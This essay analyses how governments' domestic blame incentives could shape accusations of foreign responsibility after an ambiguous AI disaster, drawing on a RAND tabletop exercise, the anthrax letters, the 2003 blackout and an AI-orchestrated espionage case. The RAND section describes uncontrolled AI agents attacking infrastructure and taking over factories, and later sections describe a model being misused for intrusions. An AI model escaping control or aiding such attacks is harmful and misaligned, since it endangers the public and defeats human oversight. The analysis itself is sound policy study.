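# How domestic blame incentives would shape responses to an ambiguous AI catastrophe

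## Why an unexplained AI disaster tempts leaders to blame another country

An ambiguous AI catastrophe is large-scale harm in which an AI system played some part, but the system's origin, its operator or the cause of its behaviour is still unknown or disputed. Governments and the companies whose products may be involved have to speak and act before these questions are settled. One option is foreign blame, which means publicly holding another country, or a company or group tied to it, responsible for the harm. The charge may be correct, since states do attack one another through computer networks, and a government with good evidence of an attack can have strong reasons to announce it quickly. But a leader can also gain at home from making the charge before the evidence is in. That gain depends partly on matters unrelated to the evidence, such as who permitted the technology and whether anyone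 could disprove the charge in time.

### Three situations

The first situation is a cyberattack of unknown origin carried out by AI agents, systems that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little or no human direction. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise about such an attack that RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times from spring 2025. Participants, including current and former officials, played the US president's senior security advisers. They learned that an attack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, that similar attacks had occurred worldwide, and that nobody knew who was behind them.

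In the second case, a country's own frontier system (one of the most capable AI systems at the time) fails. A domestic company trained it, domestic regulators let it operate, and perhaps a ministry bought it. The obvious explanation is domestic, but for some weeks nobody can rule out sabotage, tampering with the training data or an intrusion from abroad.

In the third situation, investigators establish that a copy of a foreign open-weights model did the damage. Anyone can download such a model's trained parameters, alter them and run the model without the developer's knowledge. The investigators know where the model came from but may know nothing else.

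### What attribution has to establish

Attribution is the work of establishing responsibility from evidence. After an AI disaster it consists of three separate questions:

- Which system caused the harm?
- Who ran it?
- Is any state answerable for what that person or group did?

Lin's Hoover Institution essay *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* draws similar distinctions for ordinary hacking. It separates the machine an intrusion came from, the person who operated it, and the party ultimately responsible. In its example, the target is a Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas whose 84-year-old owner knows nothing about the attack. The man controlling her computer is in Greece, but he is a Chinese citizen and belongs to a Russian crime group. The head of that group recently had dinner with a friend in the Russian security service.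 The friend complained about activity at the San Francisco site but did not mention hacking.

Network records can lead investigators to Karen and then, with luck, to the computer in Greece. They cannot show that George was using it, since someone may have stolen his password. Even if investigators fully identify George, the responsible party could still be Greece, China, the crime group or Russia. Lin thinks one could make a plausible case for any of them. He argues that without a broad international agreement on which rule to apply, the choice depends on policy and political judgement as well as facts.

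An AI agent in George's place adds further steps. The organisation that trained the model (the developer), the owner of the computers it runs on (the host) and whoever put it to work (the operator) may be separate parties in different countries. If the model ran on its provider's servers, the provider may have kept records of who asked for what. If the operator downloaded a copy instead, the developer won't have those records. The harm may also have been unintended. Lin notes that attribution normally becomes a concern only after investigators have decided that an incident involved foul play. With an autonomous agent, that decision may itself take a long time. The players in RAND's exercise asked for ways to find the agents' origin or owner and to tell an accident from an attack.

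The third question is partly legal. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), a guide from a Geneva policy centre, sets out the main ways conduct can count as a state's own. The actor may be an organ of the state, may exercise governmental authority on its behalf, or may act on its instructions or under its direction or control. None of these depends on where a company trained a model or where a server is located. UNIDIR's *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents* (2023), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, likewise treats the technical, legal and political aspects of attribution as distinct, though intertwined.

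In public argument, people tend to confuse the questions of which AI system was involved, who used it, and whether a government was responsible. "A Chinese model did this" identifies the system, but it easily becomes "China did this", which blames the government. There is a precedent from Estonia in 2007, when a flood of traffic overwhelmed much of the country's internet infrastructure. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) recounts that the first accusations were against Russia, which denied responsibility, and that the authorities eventually fined an Estonian citizen of Russian ethnicity. The fine at least partly established who carried out the attack, but not whether any official in Moscow was involved.

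Investigators can still sometimes attribute an attack. Lin describes how, in 2013, the security company Mandiant traced a long espionage campaign to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Its evidence was blocks of internet addresses in Shanghai, keyboards set to simplified Chinese, a list of victims that matched China's strategic industries, and a military unit in the same area with a similar mission. Mandiant expressed high confidence in the link to the unit while remaining unsure of the hackers' real names, so investigators can sometimes identify the organization responsible before they fully identify the people who carried out the attack. But the intrusions had been going on since 2006, and a government facing a disaster has only days to decide who was responsible.

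Who or what caused the disaster matters because the sensible responses conflict. Players in RAND's exercise regarded an attack by China as an act of war that called for moves to pre-empt China elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China, and if an AI agent was acting on its own, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. Smith and colleagues report that the players saw these options as mutually exclusive. A mistaken accusation could therefore alienate the government whose help was most urgently needed.

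### Who has a stake in the answer

At least six parties have something to win or lose from the public explanation:

- The incumbent, meaning the party or leader in government when the disaster happens, has to answer for what the state permitted, bought, subsidised or failed to inspect.
- The opposition has an interest in keeping those decisions in view. It can also attack the government as weak towards a foreign adversary.
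- The developer of the system faces lawsuits, lost customers and possibly the loss of its permission to operate. It also holds evidence and expertise that investigators need.
- Competing developers may gain customers from a rival's failure, or may suffer with it if the government restricts the whole industry.
- Security agencies possess secret intelligence on foreign actors, which they may be unwilling to reveal. They may also have missed a warning.
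- The accused state can deny the charge, open its records or retaliate, and it has a public of its own to consider.

Several of these parties have some authority on the facts. *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* traces how governments and private companies came to issue public attributions, and argues that political, commercial and legal constraints skew the picture of cyber conflict these attributions give. An AI developer that announces its own forensic findings would face similar constraints. The government may find it hard to check those findings because, as players in the RAND exercise remarked, AI talent is mostly in the private sector and much of the relevant data belongs to the owners and operators of the affected networks.

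### Why blame abroad relieves a government

When a disaster has a domestic cause, people ask who approved the system, who decided that the tests were sufficient, and who allowed it to be connected to the power grid. A government that promoted the technology as a source of growth or military strength is in a poor position to answer. Blaming a foreign attacker shifts attention to defence, where the government appears as the country's protector. A state can be attacked and also have neglected its defences, but a legislature busy with sanctions has less time for an inquiry into licensing.

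Incumbents have reason to expect harsh treatment if they don't blame another country. Kellogg Insight's *When Disaster Almost Strikes, Who Takes the Heat?* (2026) summarises experiments in which people blamed political leaders even for near-disasters, and blamed leaders of the other party more. Research on publics rallying behind their leaders under outside threat, and on leaders who seek conflict abroad to distract from trouble at home, gives some reason to expect that blaming a foreign culprit would help incumbents.

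It is unclear how much blaming another country helps a leader, and it can backfire. *When blame avoidance backfires* (Porumbescu, Moynihan and colleagues, 2022) tested the best-known recent attempt, President Trump's use of the term "Chinese virus". In June 2020, when more than 120,000 Americans had died of Covid-19, the researchers gave 1,439 US residents short texts about the shortage of tests. The texts used either "Chinese virus" or "COVID-19". The researchers then asked who had done a bad job and analysed the written answers. People who had read "Chinese virus" were more likely to blame Trump, and this effect came mainly from conservatives. Separate multiple-choice answers showed no increase in blame for the Chinese government. However, the participants came from an online convenience sample, and they were reacting to a label months into the pandemic, when many had already formed a view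 of the government's performance. A specific accusation on the second day of a disaster might work better.

*The Public Costs of Claiming and Deflecting Blame in Managing Crises (2022)* reports survey experiments in which elected executives who accepted blame kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because accepting it made them look like better leaders. In Turkey, Aytaç tested messages on more than two thousand citizens during a currency crisis, some of them blaming the West, the global economy or the central bank. According to Political Science Now's *For Turkey's Erdoğan, Changing the Subject Is More Effective*, messages that moved attention to national security threats worked better than those that shifted blame for the economy. Accusing a foreign state after an AI disaster would both shift blame and move attention to a security threat, so it is hard to predict from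 this result how well it would work.

A government that blames another country also risks looking powerless. Edwards and colleagues point out that Syria did not at first blame Israel for destroying a nuclear facility, and that Japan did not directly accuse China of halting rare-earth exports to put pressure on it. Once a government makes an accusation, people will ask what it plans to do next, and a government with no good answer may prefer to stay silent.

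### A simple model of the decision

The following inequality is an original illustration of the trade-off, with invented numbers; it does not come from the literature. A leader gains from accusing a foreign party now, compared with waiting, when

G > (1 − p) × r × L

- G is the political gain from accusing now over waiting.
- p is the leader's own estimate of the probability that the foreign party is responsible.
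- r is the chance of a credible refutation if the charge is false. A refutation is credible if the leader's own public believes it and it arrives while the accusation still matters politically.
- L is the political loss if that happens.

The right-hand side is the expected loss. The leader suffers a loss only if the charge is false and somebody convincingly shows that it is. If L is 30 and p is 0.3, the leader thinks the charge is more likely false than true, and the expected loss is 21 × r.

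| G | r | Expected loss | Result of accusing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 4.2 | +5.8 |
| 10 | about 0.48 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 16.8 | −6.8 |
| 4 | about 0.19 | 4 | 0 |

With a gain of 10, accusing another country benefits the leader as long as r, the chance of refutation, stays below about 0.48. With these numbers, the leader's estimate of guilt, p, affects the decision only once r exceeds one third. When r is 0.2, for example, r × L is only 6, so even a leader who is certain that the charge is false comes out ahead by 4. At r = 0.8, accusing benefits the leader only if p is above about 0.58.

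The last row shows the effect of making it easier for leaders to wait. Suppose an investigating body has promised a report on a fixed date, and leaders can respectably answer the press with "wait for the report." If that lowers G from 10 to 4, the break-even chance of refutation drops to about 0.19. At r = 0.2, the payoff from making the accusation falls from 5.8 to -0.2, even though the accusation is no easier to disprove.

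Edwards and colleagues have published a more elaborate "blame game" between an attacker and a victim, which also counts what the victim loses by doing nothing. The victim does not know whether the attacker is vulnerable, meaning that blame would hurt it. Blaming is the better choice when the victim's estimate of the probability that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds (C − n) / (g + C), where g is the gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker, C the loss from blaming one that blame cannot hurt, and n the loss from doing nothing. If g is 10 and C is 30 (again invented figures), raising n from 5 to 20 lowers the threshold from about 0.63 to 0.25. A public that punishes inaction thus makes accusations on weak evidence more attractive. The model excludes cases in which the victim blames a party it knows to be innocent, and it treats the victim as a single player, whereas the earlier inequality concerns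 a leader's fortunes at home.

After the Madrid train bombings of 11 March 2004, which killed 191 people, the Spanish government immediately blamed ETA, the Basque separatist organisation, and was soon refuted. ETA was a domestic group, so this is not a case of foreign blame. The United Nations Security Council met at 12:35 that afternoon, unanimously condemned the attacks as the work of ETA and adjourned at 12:40 (United Nations, 2004). Leopold (2004) reported that members had no way of checking the charge and took Spain's word for it. O'Donnell's *Naming and Shaming* (2006) calls it a case of mistaken identity. Police later surrounded seven suspects who were said to belong to a Moroccan Islamist group, and Spain told the Council in a letter that its conclusion was "not borne out by the facts that emerged later" (Majorca Daily Bulletin, *Spain regrets getting UN to blame ETA for Madrid bombing*,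 2004).

By the time the letter came in April, the government had lost an election held days after the bombings. The defeat can't simply be read as a measurement of L, because Spanish troops in Iraq were already a key issue in the campaign, as EBSCO's reference entry notes. The case does suggest that a high r requires evidence investigators can reach, as Spanish police could in Spain. After an AI disaster, much of the evidence may be on servers in the accused country, and a denial from that country's government would persuade few people in the accuser's.

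The model has several limits. Leaders may sincerely believe the charge, and because p is their own estimate, a leader who wants a foreign culprit may come to think one likely without any conscious calculation. The inequality also leaves out the danger of delay. If a foreign state is preparing a second attack, people could die during a month of investigation. In the RAND exercise, uncertainty about further attacks pushed players towards more aggressive responses. Nobody has measured G, r or L for an event of this kind, so the numbers only illustrate how the quantities interact.

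This calculation also omits retaliation by the accused state, which could follow a true charge as easily as a false one. Including the expected harm from retaliation would raise the gain needed to make accusing worthwhile. But a leader might not give that harm full weight, because much of it would fall on exporters, soldiers or the owners of computer networks, and some of it would come after the leader had left office.

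## The 2001 anthrax letters and the 2003 blackout, in which suspicion first fell abroad

The chance of refuting a false charge depends on what evidence exists and who holds it. Both differed greatly between two North American disasters that some officials or journalists first linked to another country. After anthrax was mailed to American politicians and journalists in 2001, investigators needed about six years to trace it to a flask in a US army laboratory. After the blackout of August 2003, an American and Canadian task force published a first report on the causes, which lay in Ohio, within about three months.

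### The letters and the first suspects

The first letters, to the television presenter Tom Brokaw and the *New York Post*, were postmarked 18 September 2001, one week after the September 11 attacks. Letters to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy followed, postmarked 9 October. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), at least 22 people contracted anthrax, half by inhaling spores and half through the skin, and five died. Investigators recovered four envelopes, and the department infers a fifth from an outbreak at a publishing company in Florida. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) counts "at least four and possibly five letters".

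Every note carried the date 09-11-01 and the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great". The Justice Department later concluded that the sender had worded the notes to suggest they came from a follower of al-Qaeda or a similar group. On 15 October, the day an aide opened the Daschle letter, President Bush spoke of "some possible link" to Osama bin Laden but said he had no hard evidence (Fournier, 2001, *Bush says letter to senator ‘had anthrax in it’*).

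On 20 October, the Los Angeles Times' *Answers in Anthrax Probe Only Yield More Questions* set out some circumstantial evidence for a foreign sender. Several of the September 11 hijackers had lived in New Jersey, where the letters were mailed, and one of them had shown an interest in crop-dusting aircraft. United Nations inspectors had found that Iraq had imported industrial dryers and spraying equipment useful for biological weapons. Richard Spertzel, who had led those inspections, said Iraq was certainly capable of producing the material, but when asked whether it had done so, he answered, "I don't know." The same article quoted two administration officials who had seen no link to Iraq, and leaders of the American anti-government movement who suspected that the sender was a US citizen counting on the authorities to search abroad.

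### The report of an Iraqi additive

The case against Iraq soon came to depend on the claim that the spores had been treated with an additive. Additives can keep anthrax spores in the air longer, and a government weapons programme would know how to use them. Whitehair reports in *U.S. Under Anthrax Attack; Bioterror Source Unknown* that on 25 October two newspapers quoted experts who thought the spores in the Daschle letter had a coating that only government-sponsored laboratories in the United States, the former Soviet Union or Iraq could have made.

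The next day, ABC News reporter Brian Ross said that three separate sources had told the network that initial tests had found bentonite, a clay. Ross added that only Iraq was known to have used bentonite in biological weapons. By 28 October he was citing four sources (broadcasts reprinted by Salon, 2007).

The White House denied the story from the start. Fox News reported that Ari Fleischer, the press secretary, said years later that he had told ABC before the broadcast that the story was wrong, and that ABC's White House correspondent at the time confirmed this. But Ross's original report also mentioned a second senior White House official who had backed away from Fleischer's denial, so viewers had some reason to doubt the denial.

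In the White House's *Press Briefing by Ari Fleischer* (2001) on 26 October, Fleischer gave a more careful account. He said the spores were sophisticated, but a microbiologist with a doctorate and a small, well-equipped laboratory could have made them. A foreign or state source remained possible. He said the analysis did not "yield any clues about who mailed it". When reporters pressed him, he explained that one person might have produced the anthrax and another mailed it.

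On 29 October federal officials said that further testing had found no bentonite. In a 1 November broadcast quoted by Adweek, ABC told viewers that a further chemical analysis had ruled it out. This wording suggested that a first test had detected bentonite and a better one had corrected it. Salon's *Vital unresolved anthrax questions and ABC News* (2008) argues that no test ever found any, that the sources had invented the claim, and that ABC acknowledged this only in 2007.

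The story about Iraq may also have been an honest mistake. The Justice Department recounts that an early military examination detected silicon and oxygen in the spores, and that an army scientist said publicly in late 2001 that somebody had weaponized them. More sensitive microscopy later showed that the silicon was inside the spores, where it had accumulated naturally as they grew, and the scientist withdrew his statement in 2008. Bentonite contains silicon, so the early result could have led to the story. Because ABC's sources remain unnamed, nobody outside the network can tell whether this is what happened.

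### From the strain to one flask

Scientists quickly identified the bacteria as the Ames strain, which a laboratory had isolated from a dead cow in Texas in 1981. The Texas material went to the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Maryland, which later shared the strain with other laboratories. Investigators searched transfer records and inventories and found that 15 American laboratories and three foreign ones had held it before the attacks.

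The strain alone therefore could not identify a culprit. In November 2001, a technician who had grown spores from the letters noticed a few colonies with unusual colours and textures. Investigators hoped to find the mutations that caused these differences and look for them in laboratory stocks. No suitable tests existed, so outside laboratories developed four. The FBI collected 1,070 samples of Ames anthrax and ran the tests on them over several years. Only eight samples contained all four mutations, and records linked all eight to a batch called RMR-1029. Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the army institute, had created the batch in 1997 and looked after it.

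By then the investigation had harmed an innocent scientist. Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the institute, became publicly known as a person of interest in August 2002. He had worked with the Ames strain, had circulated scenarios for an anthrax attack by post, and had filled prescriptions for an anthrax antibiotic shortly before each mailing. The antibiotic was for a persistent infection, and people in biodefence commonly wrote such scenarios. The FBI finally excluded him because he had never had access to the rooms that held RMR-1029.

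The case against Ivins combined the flask with other evidence. He spent more than 31 hours in the secure laboratory on evenings and weekends in September 2001, compared with fewer than nine in January to July combined, and could not explain why. He had no alibi for the mailings. The envelopes came from a batch sold in Maryland and Virginia, including in the area where he lived. He died after an overdose on 29 July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek charges, so no court ever tested the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

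The FBI asked the National Research Council to review its science but not its detective work, and the reviewers took no position on whether Ivins was guilty. They concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with descent from the flask RMR-1029 but did not prove it, partly because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. Even if the anthrax did descend from the flask, someone had to grow and purify new spores, which the reviewers estimated would take anywhere from two or three days to several months. They could not determine where this was done.

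Late in their work, the reviewers learned that tests had found inconsistent evidence of Ames DNA in samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme. Nobody had managed to grow live anthrax from the samples. The reviewers asked for a fuller examination that would include the classified material.

### Provenance is not authorship

The successive findings narrowed the field of suspects, but each left many people who could have sent the letters.

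| Finding | When | Who could still have done it |
|---|---|---|
| The bacteria belonged to the Ames strain | October 2001 | Anyone who could obtain it from one of 18 known laboratories |
| The sender used a mailbox in Princeton, New Jersey | August 2002 | Anyone who could get to the mailbox |
| The FBI linked the spores to flask RMR-1029 | 2007 | Up to 377 people with access to secure areas in two army buildings, and staff at two outside laboratories |

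Investigators needed door records, shift patterns, envelopes and interviews to trace the flask to Ivins. Investigators who know where a material came from know whom to question, but they still have to find out who used it and on whose orders.

Most people had no trouble separating these questions in the anthrax case. The anthrax came from a US government laboratory, and the FBI's chief suspect was a US government employee, yet few took this as proof that the US government had attacked its own senators. If the flask, RMR-1029, had been in Baghdad, the same laboratory evidence would have supported the same limited conclusion, that someone had obtained spores from a government stock, but many Americans would probably have treated it as proof of an Iraqi attack. The spores in RMR-1029 also had a mixed origin. An army site in Utah had grown most of them, and Ivins had added some of his own. A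 downloaded AI model that several people have altered in turn raises the same difficulty.

### The blackout's first day

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began a few minutes after 4 p.m. It affected an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003), and parts of Ontario had rolling power cuts for more than a week.

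Within hours of the blackout, officials in each country had blamed the other. A spokesman for the Canadian prime minister, Jean Chrétien, said lightning had struck a power plant on the American side of the Niagara region. Firehouse's *Canada Blames Power Outage on Lightning* (2003) reported the plant operator's reply that the plant had never stopped running and that no lightning had hit it. CBS News recounts that Canadian officials then blamed a fire at a Niagara plant, and later a fire at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The defence minister, John McCallum, told reporters that the Pennsylvania fire had set off the whole cascade. He did not name the plant and later seemed to downgrade the fire to an "outage", according to the Southeast Missourian's *Canada blames outage on fire lightning*.

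Meanwhile, a spokeswoman for New York's governor, George Pataki, said that a transmission problem from Canada was the most likely cause of the blackout, The Washington Times (2003) reported. Officials in New York and Washington agreed that they saw no sign of terrorism, which removed the most dangerous explanation on the first day.

Canadian officials were right that the 2003 blackout began in the United States, but they wrongly attributed it to lightning, fires and a problem in Pennsylvania. A government that guesses the right country may later appear to have known more than it did. Anyone judging an early accusation should therefore ask whether it proved correct and what evidence the accuser had at the time.

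### The joint task force

On 15 August, the day after the blackout, President Bush and Prime Minister Chrétien ordered a joint task force to find the causes and recommend ways to prevent another. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force published an interim report in November. It sent the two leaders its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) with a letter dated 31 March 2004, and released the report on 5 April, less than eight months after the blackout.

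The trouble had begun in northern Ohio, where a high-voltage line in the area of the utility FirstEnergy sagged in the heat and touched overgrown trees. EBSCO's *Northeastern blackout of 2003* explains that the utility's technicians did not realise how serious the situation was becoming because their alarm system had malfunctioned. By 4:05 pm the failures were spreading across the grid. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Task force* (2004) says the final report blamed operator error, poor line maintenance and a shortage of reactive power, which operators need to keep voltage up. The report recommended that a single body write and enforce reliability rules.

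Both publics appear to have accepted this, though the evidence is indirect. The dispute between the governments faded, and a year after the blackout the American and Canadian co-leads, David Meyer and Nawal Kamel, issued a joint account of the repairs and reforms so far (Power System Outage Task Force, *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk*, 2004).

The United States and Canada were friendly, and after the first hours no one in authority was alleging a deliberate act. The two countries also ran parts of a single electrical network. A disturbance in Ohio affects instruments in Ontario, so engineers on each side could check the other's records against their own. The engineers had also worked together before. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the technical report by NERC, the North American grid reliability organisation, credits more than 100 volunteers as well as the staffs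 of NERC and its regional councils. The working group they supported had co-chairs from both countries, so its findings were hard to dismiss as one government's defence of itself.

Timing probably helped too, because the interim report came out while people still remembered the accusations and before rival explanations had years to take hold. The finding was also fairly convenient for both national governments, because a private utility was responsible for the immediate failures. One case is not enough to establish which of these features mattered most. Joint chairs might have helped less if investigators had found that a Canadian or US federal agency had ignored a warning.

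### What the accusers risked

In the decision model, r, the chance of a credible refutation, was high for the claim about bentonite, since officials contradicted it within three days. It was low for the larger charge that Iraq had sent the letters, because disproving one piece of evidence did not clear Iraq and nobody could yet show who had sent them. When the FBI traced the flask in 2007, the United States had been at war in Iraq for four years. Salon argues that the bentonite story had firmly linked Saddam Hussein to the anthrax in the public mind, although this is a critic's judgement rather than a measured effect.

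L, the political loss from being refuted, was close to zero for those who spread the story. ABC's sources were anonymous, so even if refutation had been certain, they would have lost no standing with the public. The network's reputation suffered only years later. Mistaken suspicion harmed other people, including Hatfill and the many scientists whom investigators examined and cleared. The Justice Department describes 18 of these scientists without naming them, and five of them were foreign or foreign-born.

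The administration's restraint is harder to reconcile with the expectation that incumbents like to find foreign culprits. The Independent argued at the time that, because Bush had promised to act against states that sponsored terrorists, an official finding against Iraq would have obliged him to attack it and would have broken up the coalition of Arab and Muslim countries that uneasily backed the existing war. Accusing Iraq in October 2001 may therefore have done the White House more harm than good. Naming bin Laden was much easier, because the country was already at war with his organisation and a mistake would have changed little. This suggests that what a leader gains by accusing a foreign culprit depends on what the leader would have to do next. The administration's caution is therefore weak evidence about how a government without those commitments would behave.

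In the blackout, r was close to one, but officials accused each other anyway because they had little to lose. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an official thought the charge as likely true as false, r was 0.95 and L was only 3. The expected loss would be about 1.4, so even a small gain, such as having an answer for reporters that evening, would justify making the accusation. Good evidence deters false accusations only if the accuser expects to suffer for making them. The weak deterrence hardly mattered between Canada and the United States, since neither country was going to retaliate over a power cut.

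### How far the comparison with AI goes

The anthrax in the letters resembled an AI model in that it could be copied and many organisations held it legitimately. An attacker can also easily plant a false trail in both cases. The letters praised Allah, and an AI agent's instructions could be written in Mandarin or Russian for the same reason. But only 18 known laboratories had the Ames strain, and a grand jury could demand samples from them. For an open-weights model, there may be no list of holders to subpoena. The anthrax investigators also had fibres, powder and a contaminated mailbox, and most of their evidence was inside the United States.

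The blackout is in some ways closer to the failure of a frontier AI system. A private company's software failed without its operators noticing, and the damage crossed a border through connected networks before anyone understood it. But American and Canadian grid engineers already shared data and standards. Rival AI developers guard their models and logs as trade secrets, and their governments may guard them as military secrets. If Washington and Beijing created a task force the day after an AI disaster, it would have to negotiate access that those engineers largely already had.

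As one of the country's leading anthrax experts, Ivins advised the FBI early in its investigation and examined material from the attacks. In 2002 he also supplied samples from his own flask, but the Justice Department later called the samples questionable. Similarly, after an AI disaster, the people best able to interpret a model's behaviour may work for the company that built it, and investigators will have to use those employees' knowledge without relying on evidence they supply.

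## A cyberattack whose author is unknown

Investigators of the anthrax letters and the 2003 blackout had physical evidence and could usually demand to see it. After an attack by AI agents, investigators might have only computer files, some of them stored in other countries. In RAND's exercise, players advised a president before anyone knew who was responsible.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Smith and colleagues ran their scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times over two months, with different players each time. Each run took two hours. The players acted as the senior committee of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator played the president's national security adviser.

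The exercise had two turns. In the first, the players learned of the attack that had killed 26people in Los Angeles, but they were not told who was responsible. The second turn was set about a week later, after investigators had confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through networks worldwide and had begun taking control of factories, and nobody knew their motives.

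In the first turn of every run, the players debated who was most likely responsible, because their advice ranged from treating the attack as an act of war by China to asking China for help. In the second turn of every run, they considered international cooperation vital, including with China. A president who had already begun mobilising around Taiwan would have found that cooperation very hard to obtain. The players also wished the two governments had already set up a back channel for such an emergency.

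Some measures seemed right to the players whoever was responsible:

- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and of military systems such as command and communications
- isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles

None of these requires the government to name a culprit. But they are slow, and the players doubted that the government could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale. They did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's standing list of critical sectors. A president could make an accusation with only a press conference, but one who followed this advice might have little to show the public for several days, except that things people relied on had been switched off.

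The players also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the confusion, but deterrent moves could easily look like accusations. If the United States sent warships towards Taiwan as a precaution, people in Beijing and in the United States might see it as a response to a Chinese attack.

### What the exercise leaves out

Of the 50 players in the four runs, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. All 11 players in the fourth run had worked in government, compared with one of the 12 in the third. RAND chose people with relevant experience and made small changes to the scenario between runs. The designers deliberately emphasised the loss of control over AI, so the ending does not show how likely rogue agents are compared with a Chinese attack. Smith and colleagues do not report how many players suspected China.

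The exercise provides even less evidence about domestic politics. It included no approaching election, no press and no opposition leader demanding that the president name the attacker. The players advised an imaginary president in private, so they could change their minds in the second turn without political consequences.

The players chose to discuss the public's reaction in only two runs. In the first turn, they worried about panic. In the second, some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others warned that this could wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Both groups wanted a plan for public messages, but the report describes no discussion of how an accusation might affect a president's standing with voters.

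### When the attackers use a hosted model

A president's wait for better evidence would depend largely on which model the agents ran on. If it was a hosted model, which runs on its provider's servers, the provider's records may link the attack to a group of users within days.

A 2025 espionage case shows both the value and the limits of such records. In mid-September, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, detected suspicious activity on its service. It spent the next ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts and notifying victims and authorities. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful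 of successful intrusions. The company estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

In a summary published on 13 November, Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state-sponsored group. The full report does not explain why, but Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, gave some of the reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The usage logs showed that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence that he could not disclose.

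The logs are good evidence of which system the attackers used and how they used it, but the evidence that China was responsible is less direct. Attackers can easily fake activity that follows Chinese office hours and holidays, and a comparison with earlier groups is only as reliable as the attributions of those groups' attacks. No public evidence shows that an official ordered the attack.

Outsiders could not check the rest. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other organisations recognise the same attacker in their own networks. Klein replied that the company had shared these privately with partners. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) contrasted the report with a recent publication by American and allied agencies on another Chinese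 campaign, which included detailed indicators. The Express Tribune also noted that analysts lacked the evidence to verify the report independently, and relayed a report that the embassy in Washington had declined to comment.

Other critics questioned the attackers' motives. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it would have made more sense for Chinese state hackers to build something in-house than to use a major American model whose provider was likely to notice them. She suspected that they wanted to be seen, perhaps to send Washington a message. Someone trying to frame China might have acted the same way, though Saade did not suggest this and no public evidence supports it.

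Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told a US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. He meant that Anthropic was using the incident to obtain rules that would favour it. Meta also develops AI models, so it had a stake in those rules too.

None of these critics showed that the attribution was wrong, but only one company could examine the records in full. That company had about two months to prepare its announcement after detecting the campaign, and still had to correct its summary the next day. It had claimed thousands of requests per second, when the true figure was thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

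After a deadly attack, the company holding the records could also face lawsuits over its model's role. It would benefit from a finding that a skilled foreign state was responsible, because failing to stop amateurs would look worse. Nothing suggests that such an incentive influenced the finding on GTG-1002, but a government relying on a provider's conclusion would need to see the logs behind it.

Even complete logs can point to the wrong person. Attackers sometimes steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The account linked to a stolen key belongs to another victim, much like the Arkansas computer in Lin's example.

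### When there are no provider records

Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* argues that GTG-1002 came to light only because it used a proprietary model whose provider could observe it. Attackers who run downloaded weights on their own computers avoid this observation. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They’re Happening* (Egan and Nie, 2026) adds that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack used new AI capabilities. Even when a model is hosted, investigators may be unable to get information from its provider if the provider is in another country. According to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal uses of their products.

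After an attack on Taiwan in July 2026, investigators had no AI provider to ask. Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI...* reports that the Israeli security company Dream found an online archive of 1,395 files from the operation. At times, eight AI agents worked in parallel. Over four days, the agents compromised at least 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

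Even with the attackers' own files, Dream could not determine which model had run the agents, so nobody could know whether any provider had useful records. The main clue to the attackers' identity was that the operators' internal messages were in Simplified Chinese. Dream considered a connection to China highly probable but did not attribute the attack to a country or group. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* notes that the order of the targets also matched known Chinese intelligence priorities, but that the link to China rested on Dream's analysis alone.

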